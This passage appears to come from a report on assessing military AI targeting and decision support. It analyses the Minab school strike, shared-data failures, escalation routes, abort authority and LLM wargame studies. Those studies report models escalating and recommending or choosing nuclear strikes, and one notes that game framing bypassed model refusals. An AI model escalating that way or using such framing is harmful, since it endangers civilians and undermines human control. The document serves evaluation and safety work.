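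Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores has no clear meaning, because the scores are rankings. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does one with scores of 3, 4 and 5, although the first may destroy a school and the second may delay a report. A sensible team acts on every failure with a severity score of 10, whatever the product. The method also tends to examine failures one at a time. Because it starts from parts that fail, it can miss accidents that happen while every part works as designed.

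System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for those. It treats an accident as a failure of control. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. In the third step it takes each control action and asks how that action could be unsafe. For the action "pass a nomination to the authorising officer", the invented cell's team might write:

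- Not given when needed: a reviewer holds back a missile launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops.
- Given when unsafe: a reviewer passes a building that is now a school.
- Given at the wrong time: a reviewer passes a building an hour before new images arrive that show families sheltering in it.
- Left in force too long: a nomination stays valid for ten days after a single check.

In the fourth step, the team asks why a competent person would do each of these things. In the school example, the reviewer believes the building is a barracks because the map labels it as one, and the map draws on the target database. An analyst has seen the playground but recorded it in a tool that does not feed the database. Every part of the system is working, but the diagram shows no link from the analyst's tool to the database. The team can turn this gap into a requirement, for example that no nomination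 of a fixed site goes forward unless somebody has confirmed the site's use within the past 30 days.

Neither method gives a probability, and both depend on what the team knows. If nobody on the team has heard of the analyst's tool, it won't be in the diagram. The people who do the daily work should therefore take part, including junior staff who know which notes never reach anyone.

### The strike on the school in Minab

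On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation. The public account, which goes back more than a decade, relies on satellite images and on current and former officials, most of them anonymous.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, showed that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the site had lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. American target data still classed the building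 as military. One person familiar with the strike said the records identified it as a factory, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the tool had no link to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

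The imagery was reportedly seven years old, but its age cannot be the whole explanation. The site would already have looked like a school in an image from 2019, since The Washington Post found a play area there in Google Earth imagery from as early as 2017. A newer image would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the label.

By 2026 the Pentagon also had far fewer people whose job was to make such comparisons. In 2022 it had started a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported from officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review that cuts had removed about 90 percent of the civilian-harm staff. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to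 one, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. (The headline of that partisan newsletter goes further than its text, which lists three causes.)

In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the target set. CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets, and that analysts had time to update only those that seemed most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Records for lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab, were not updated, as 袁 (2026) relays for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the information needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for what two sources called "expediency", according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

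American procedure also includes target vetting, but it is optional, and it is still unclear whether Central Command vetted the targets. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Maven then listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Some Central Command personnel trusted the recommendations too much, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Erfan adds that some personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

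The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written in March, reports three missiles. It says the principal moved students into a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room.

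Reported death tolls differ. The UN mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. A letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gave a total of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). But other accounts, including a UN communication in July, give 168 as the total for adults and children combined, so some of the difference may come from a mislabelled figure.

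On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A formal investigation followed that month, and its findings reached Central Command in April, but progress then stalled. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active missile base. On 24 June, President Trump said of the missile, "I don't think it was us," although the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

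The delay has practical consequences. Sources told CNN that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still planning strikes on Iran. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all available intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

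### Whether people or AI caused it

In March, most reporting blamed people for the strike on an Iranian girls' school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school had a website and had been online for years.

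A similar failure occurred without AI in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of old maps. An American airstrike on the embassy killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Bloomberg's September account and the March reports are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People misclassified the building, or failed to update an old classification, long before Maven was involved. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then passed the error on as a recommendation, and staff gave it more weight than the underlying record justified. Just Security had warned in March that software could give an old label a false appearance of analytical confidence.

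Albergotti's claim about what AI would have caught depends on the type of AI and the data it was given. Software that compares old and new images might well have detected the wall, but software that ranks database entries would have had no data showing it. According to Albergotti, people review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and normally ask for a computer-vision comparison of the images if they see an anomaly. Reviewers therefore requested the best check only if they already suspected a problem, and an outdated record gave them little reason to suspect one.

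Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but everyone involved in the strike seems to have relied on someone else for the facts behind that decision. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to find bad intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, nobody had been assigned to find bad intelligence, though staff thought the software was doing it.

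### Which tests would have caught each link

Most of the reported failures belong to known types that an assessor could have looked for without knowing about Minab, although it is easy to design a test for an accident that has already happened.

| Reported failure | Test before deployment | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| The building's label was out of date | Audit of a random sample of target records | It would have revealed the general problem, but this particular building only by luck |
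| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Tracing a marked correction through every tool | Yes, if the assessor knew about the tool |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale records | Asking users what the system checks, and seeding stale records | Very likely |
| Vetting was optional | An exercise with more targets than analysts can vet | Probably, though an exercise has less pressure than a war |
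| Commanders bypassed warnings | Trying to push an expired record through the software | It would have shown that they could, though not that they would |
| Civilian-harm staff had mostly gone | None | No, if the cuts came after the assessment |

The Defense Intelligence Agency's database contains thousands of locations. If there were 5,000, a random sample of 300 would have a 6 percent chance of including any particular building. If 5 percent of the records were stale, the same sample would contain about 15 stale ones, enough to alarm a commander. To find an individual school before a strike, somebody has to screen every record, for instance by comparing each one with public maps. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could do this automatically and send anomalies to a person.

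The last row calls for a different kind of safeguard, because Maven was in use long before the cuts. Even an excellent assessment at its introduction would not have covered the organisation as it was in 2026. Large staff cuts, like new software versions, should trigger a reassessment.

Two common checks would probably have missed this error. An accuracy test of Maven's computer vision measures whether it recognises objects in images, but the error was in a record. Just Security points out that military lawyers take part at every level of American targeting, but that a legal review based on the same stale classification would not have revealed the mistake.

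### When the reviewer uses the same faulty data

The estimate of 2.4 wrong approvals a shift in the invented cell assumes that reviewers accept 20 percent of wrong advice, whatever its cause.

Now suppose that the six wrong nominations of converted buildings all come from an outdated database, and that the reviewers' map draws on the same database. Reviewers who are just as diligent as before compare each of these nominations with the map, find that the two agree, and approve it. They approve all six, along with 20 percent of the other six wrong nominations, for a total of 7.2 wrong approvals.

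For errors like the six converted buildings, a new source of information helps far more than a second reviewer. If a second reviewer is added and the two reviewers' mistakes on the other six nominations are independent, only 4 percent of those get past both, but the six converted buildings still do. The total number of missed errors falls only from 7.2 to about 6.2, while the cell's reviewing work doubles. If the first reviewer instead receives a recent image from a separate source, and uses it to catch 80 percent of the converted-building errors too, the total falls to 2.4.

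Targets for American strikes normally need approval from a three-star commander, after lawyers and intelligence staff examine them. At Minab, these people could have agreed in good faith while all relying on the same database entry, and their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation.

An assessor can check for this on paper. For every check in the targeting cycle, the assessor lists the information the reviewer consults and traces each item to its origin. Two screens that draw on one database count as one source, as do two intelligence reports that quote the same informant. If every path for a type of target leads back to one record, the assessor should treat that record as unchecked, however many people sign off. A seeded-error trial can then confirm the finding. The assessor plants an error in the source record, so that the error appears on every screen that draws on that record,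 and counts how many reviewers notice.

### Central Command's changes

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

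Using more AI is a reasonable response to an accident that involved over-reliance on AI, because software can consistently do the tedious work of checking thousands of old records against current images and public maps. The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it does not come from the database that was wrong. An AI check that only reread the old intelligence would rely on the same faulty information.

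Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building and an analyst removes it from one list, the old label stays in the source database until somebody changes it there, and another planner may nominate the building again. The trace test would show whether corrections now reach the source database.

Flags also take time to resolve. Suppose a similar tool in the invented cell flags five of the six wrong converted buildings, none of the other errors, and 10 percent of the 228 correct nominations. Reviewers would get about 28 flags a shift, and five would be right. Resolving them at an extra half-hour each would take 14 hours, but the six reviewers have only 12 hours left between them after their normal checks. Under that pressure they might start to dismiss flags, as commanders reportedly did with the database warnings before the war.

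Reviewers may also assume that an unflagged nomination has been cleared. Some staff reportedly made that assumption about Maven before Minab, when they had much less reason to, and a tool built to find such errors gives them more reason to make it again. An assessor should measure how thoroughly reviewers check unflagged nominations before and after the tool is introduced. The trial should also include converted buildings that the developers have never seen. The Minab school is now a poor test case because the developers presumably made sure that the new version would catch it.

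## Escalation risk

Escalation risk is the chance that using the system will start, widen or intensify a conflict without its users intending it. A strike-planning cell can help to widen a war even if it catches every wrong target nomination. Accuracy tests are a poor measure of this risk because an attack on a correctly identified radar may provoke an enemy more than a mistaken attack on an empty shed.

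### Five routes to escalation

Decision-support systems can shorten the time leaders take to deliberate. Waiting often helps in a crisis, since an enemy column may turn back or an ambassador may call. When software produces a finished strike plan within minutes, waiting starts to look like a missed opportunity, and the people who decide whether to fight come under the same time pressure as the reviewers. During an exercise, an assessor can measure the time between a recommendation and the decision, and note whether anyone consulted the political leadership in between.

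False warnings of attack were a danger before AI decision-support systems existed. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. A system that merges data from many sensors into one conclusion could hide details like the missile count that made him doubt the warning. To test for this, the assessor feeds a false launch report into an exercise and observes whether the staff look for an independent source before they propose a response.

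Recommendations can also be biased towards force. The cause may be the training data, the instructions, or a menu that omits waiting and negotiating. The assessor should run many scenarios and count how many of the system's option lists include a serious alternative to force, then swap the countries' names and count again.

A system can find more targets than the political aim requires. Suppose the government wants the invented cell only to stop rocket fire from one district, which would take the destruction of 60 launchers and depots. The system correctly nominates 228 targets a shift. If the cell strikes everything it lawfully can, in one shift it will hit almost four times as many targets as it needs to, and the enemy may reasonably conclude that the aim is now to destroy its army. An assessor can ask the staff which aim each approved target serves, and count the strikes made after that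 aim has been achieved.

An adversary may also misread the intent behind strikes carried out at machine speed. Forty strikes in an hour could be the start of an invasion or just a backlog of strikes approved at once, and the adversary could not tell which. Assessors can test for this in an exercise by having a separate team play the adversary. The team sees only what an adversary would see and writes down after each turn what it thinks the other side wants. If the team regularly overstates the other side's aims, the pace of the strikes is misleading it.

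### Wargames with language models in 2024

Most of the published experiments concern bias towards force and use wargames in which large language models choose or recommend a country's actions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting points (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

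"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action in a simulated 14-day wargame by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. Scores rose early in the game for all five models, and no model significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7 percent.

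The average scores are misleading, however, and a commander who used them to choose between GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat would have picked the more violent model. Over ten games from the neutral start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, but none of them were violent, and its points came from posturing and non-violent escalation. Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions a game and launched about four nuclear strikes over the ten games.

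*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president in two moves, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times per set-up, writing out a six-person team's discussion and choices. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones.

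GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models chose the order to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon pick targets. When the models wrote out a discussion first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the teams.

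### Simulated crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a ladder from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with tactical nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only the actions' descriptions, not their scores.

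In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the game's accident rule raised it to the top. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of being raised one to three steps higher than intended, and the opponent never learns that it was an accident. This makes the game a rare test of what happens when an opponent mistakes an accident for a deliberate choice, although the opponent is also a model.

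GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of the highest step it reached was 175, which is nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack, in games with one. A side that was losing at the deadline had lost for good, but the models had as much time to think as in the other games, so the result doesn't show what happens when leaders have less time to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

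The game's rules also reward escalation. The side that picks the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and enough territory wins the game, so a model that keeps escalating may just be playing well. This makes the 95 percent figure a poor forecast of what the same models would do elsewhere. The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, though, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model.

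League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's when AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players could write their own moves and set their own goals, and they avoided war, including when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that objectives matter more than a model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference between their game and Payne's explains the result.

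Two larger experiments used the model as an adviser. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision at the end of a board-game crisis. The options ranged from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Launching always won, and the opponent could not retaliate. Each model faced three situations in four languages, 30 times each, and was scored on how often it launched. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, never launched when its side was level or well ahead, but launched in 90 percent of runs when it would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every situation and language.

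*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested which courses of action eight models recommended in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the countries and framings and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

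GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. In Touchent's experiment it launched almost every time, in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, and in Jensen's it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of responses. The settings differed somewhat, but such a large spread from one model must come mostly from the set-up. None of these figures is a general escalation rate for GPT-5.2, and an assessor can't look up such a rate for any other model either.

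### How far the results apply to decision support

Critics can object that nothing is at stake in a simulation. Rivera and colleagues partly anticipated this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, without mentioning a simulation. Human wargamers face no real consequences either, and League and Dawson point out that games also make people more inclined to act. But the framing clearly matters. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore describe how models behave once the game framing has bypassed any initial refusals. A military customer might also remove those refusals, which would make the rates more relevant.

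The results are also very sensitive to wording. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when it was already winning. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while specifying Japanese instead gave a rate of 37 percent. Answers varied even when the prompt was identical. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, all five runs agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases the same prompt produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice.

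Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as encouraging. They partly reran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model, running each version ten times. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

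Their remedy is easy to apply and worth using, but they state their conclusion too confidently. Even if nuclear strikes occurred in about a quarter of all games, a sample of ten could contain none. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their objectives, so the advice may have become safer because it became useless. If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, other words could probably raise it. A military command that relies on a prompt to limit escalation therefore has to control who can edit that prompt.

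Models' recommendations also depend on which countries are involved. In Jensen's scenarios, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese, a difference that is harder to explain by doctrine. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so an assessor needs to test each model with the country names swapped.

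A more basic objection is that military decision-support systems advise people, whereas the models in Rivera's and Payne's games acted as leaders. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues argue that over-reliance could still leave the model in charge in practice, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens. Touchent and Jensen asked models for advice, but did not give that advice to human decision-makers. A staff officer might reject every nuclear threat that GLM proposed, or might come to see such threats as normal because they keep appearing on the list.

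People also escalate without help from AI. In the Taiwan Strait game, human teams that had been aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second 94 percent of the time, compared with 98 to 100 percent for the models. Human teams that had started with de-escalation turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. GPT-4 did so 73 percent of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so about 85 percent of the time. Payne overstates the study's findings by describing the models as "significantly more aggressive" than people. Rivera and colleagues, however, cite similar wargames in which people were more cautious than their models. Payne, Touchent and Jensen had no human players, so their results cannot show whether a model would make a human staff more or less likely to escalate.

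These experiments justify suspicion of any system that suggests courses of action. They are much weaker evidence about a system like the one in the invented cell, which nominates and ranks targets but doesn't propose national strategy. With such a system, escalation is more likely to come from too many targets or from an enemy misreading the pace of operations. None of the published wargames described here tests either risk with human staff.

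### Testing the same teams with and without the system

An assessment of decision support has to include the people who receive the advice. Each human team plays one crisis with the system and one without it. A team that has already played a crisis knows how it develops, so the assessor needs two different crises of similar difficulty. Half the teams play the first crisis with the system and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse, so that practice does not favour either condition.

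For the invented cell, each team would include reviewers, an authorising officer, a commander and someone playing the defence minister. The crises should allow for each route to escalation: a false warning, a limited political aim that the cell could easily exceed, an opportunity to negotiate, and an opposing team that sees only the strikes. Judges who do not know which teams had the system then rate each outcome on a scale of severity.

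Evaluators need to report the whole distribution of scores and the worst cases as well as the average. Suppose 40 teams play, and the escalation ladder runs from 0 (calm) to 10 (general war). Without the system, all 40 games end at 3. With it, 38 end at 2 and two end at 10. In this invented example, the average is lower with the system (2.4 rather than 3), even though two games end in general war and none do without it.

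Two wars in the games played with the system and none in the games without it could still be chance. If the system made no difference, both wars would occur in games played with it about one time in four. The assessor should therefore check the records of those two games for what the system recommended, who accepted it and whether anyone proposed an alternative. Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a simulation just before an escalatory step and rerunning it several times from there. If new teams take over at that point, the assessor can learn whether war was a likely result or an unusual one.

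Finding no escalation in testing is also weak evidence that a system won't escalate. By the calculation used for seeded errors, a system that never escalates in 30 games could still have a true escalation rate of nearly 10 percent. This applies to Claude Opus 4.6 in Touchent's study, which had 30 runs without a launch in each of two English situations. Even if none of the 48 expert teams that Lamparth assembled had escalated, the true rate could still be about 6 percent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists to verify that an advanced model won't cause catastrophic escalation in military use.

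AI players could play thousands of games at little cost, which is why Payne, League and Dawson want to develop them, but they cannot replace the human teams. Lamparth's models played the same way whether the prompt described their team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that imitated human decisions well could capture how strange people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough for that use. He would use such games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. An assessor could run thousands of automated games to find the crises in which the system's advice is worst, then give those crises to human teams.

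### Who should accept the risk

Suppose these tests show that the chance of an unintended wider war is at most 6 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the military operation. A government resisting an invasion might accept that risk, but accepting it for a raid on smugglers would be reckless. Reviewers and engineers cannot decide this because they do not set political aims and may not know them, or know about related plans such as secret talks due to start the next day.

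Engineers can nevertheless make the decision by accident. Whoever sets the temperature or writes the standing instructions also influences how forceful the advice will be, as Elbaum and Panter's results show. A sensible division of responsibility would be:

- Engineers list every setting that could make the advice more or less forceful, and test its effect.
- The assessor estimates the risk, including the upper limit that the tests leave open, but does not declare it acceptable.
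- The commander explains what the force would lose by restricting the system or doing without it.
- The political leader who answers for the war, usually a defence minister or head of government, accepts or rejects the risk in writing, with advice from the foreign ministry.

A minister may understand little about the software and sign whatever the commander recommends. The document the minister signs should therefore contain limits that can be judged without technical knowledge. It could require fresh political approval for strikes on early-warning radars, nuclear forces, national leaders or anything in a third country. It could also require the government to review whether the campaign still serves its aim if strikes exceed a set number per day. A minister who badly wants the campaign to succeed may accept too much risk, so the assessor should also be able to report to the legislature.

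Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the final decision, but not who is accountable for the advice that leads up to it. A written acceptance can establish who is accountable for a particular system's advice, but only for the political aim the minister had in mind. If the government's aim changes from defeating an army to getting it to negotiate, the cell needs a new acceptance before its next shift, even if the software has not changed.

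## Authority and ability to intervene or abort

A targeting staff may need to stop a single doubtful nomination or the whole decision-support system. Four powers cover most cases: rejecting a nomination, suspending a list or a class of targets, cancelling a strike that an officer has already authorised, and taking the system out of use. Someone may have one of these powers without the others. For example, a reviewer who can reject nominations may have no way to recall one that a colleague has already approved.

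For each power, an assessor should ask who holds it, what that person needs to know, how the order travels and what work continues without the system or the suspended targets. For the invented strike-planning cell, the answers might be:

| Power | Who holds it | What they need to know | How the order travels | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a nomination | The reviewer | Evidence about this target from outside the system | A button in the software, with a written reason | All other nominations |
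| Suspend a list or class | The senior reviewer for an hour, the commander for longer | That several errors share a cause | A block in the software, and calls to planners who hold copies | Other classes, while analysts check this one by hand |
| Cancel an authorised strike | The authorising officer | What is at the target now, and the time left | Radio to the firing unit, which reads the order back | Other strikes |
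| Take the system out of use | The commander | That its output is unreliable, and what the cell can do without it | An order to the cell and to every unit that receives its lists | Search and checking by hand, at a slower pace |

The second power can easily go unused because somebody has to notice a pattern first. Six of the cell's 12 wrong nominations per shift are buildings that have changed use, an average of one for each of the six reviewers. Even if every reviewer caught theirs, each would see only one odd case, and nobody would suspect the database unless somebody read the written reasons for all the rejections together.

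The fourth power depends on having a workable alternative. Suppose that finding and checking a target by hand takes one reviewer an hour. Six reviewers could then produce at most 72 nominations in a 12-hour shift, less than a third of the usual 240. A commander whose superiors expect the usual number will hesitate to switch the system off, so the superiors need to accept the lower figure in advance. The crew also has to practise searching imagery, because people who have supervised a queue for a year may have lost the skill. The cell needs this fallback in any case, since a supplier may withdraw a component.

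A person may hold the formal powers listed in the table without having real control. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy, even though those people lack the time, understanding or ability to affect the result. Such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

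### The time condition

An order to cancel a strike works only if it arrives early enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to communicate < time left before the effect is irreversible

In the invented cell, 20 minutes separate approval from launch. Eight minutes after one approval, new drone video shows a bus unloading passengers beside the target. It takes six minutes for a reviewer to notice the bus and for the information to reach the authorising officer, and an order from the officer takes another five minutes to reach the firing unit. That accounts for 19 of the 20 minutes, so the officer has one minute to decide.

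The officer may not have even that minute. If the six and five minutes are averages, with delays as likely to be longer as shorter, an officer who uses the full minute will be too late about half the time. The assessor therefore needs to know how long slow messages take, for example the time within which 95 percent of all messages arrive.

Most new information would arrive too late for this cell to act on it. If the officer needs three minutes to decide, the cell can act only on news that arrives in the first six minutes (20 − 6 − 3 − 5). That is 30 percent of the news, if it is equally likely to arrive at any moment between approval and launch. If the reviewer watching the video is allowed to send a hold straight to the firing unit, and needs one minute to notice and decide, the cell can act on news from the first 14 minutes, or 70 percent, because the hold takes five minutes to arrive (20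 − 1 − 5).

When people cannot act in time, they have to exercise control earlier. Boardman and McNeish suggest limiting where and when a system may operate and setting abort criteria in advance. The firing unit could have standing orders not to launch if its latest image of the target is more than ten minutes old.

### After launch

An artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired, but some guided weapons can be diverted in flight. A missile with a suitable data link can receive a new aim point, and an aircrew guiding a bomb by laser can steer it towards empty ground until shortly before impact. If the cell's missile flew for ten minutes and its operators could divert it until one minute before impact, the officer would have nine more minutes to abort the strike. But someone would have to keep watching the target, the link would have to work, and planners would need to have chosen a safe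 impact point beforehand.

A longer flight also gives the situation on the ground more time to change. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) examines loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The anti-personnel models in its sample can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, and their precise target is unclear at launch. The information behind an approval given at launch may therefore be outdated by the time of the strike. For each authorised strike, an officer's screen should show how much longer it can be stopped.

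### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a weapon system rather than a decision-support system, but its crews had the kind of veto that many armed forces present as human control.

On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification transponder was faulty. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by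 radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That finding clears the crew of negligence but also means the procedures allowed the mistake.

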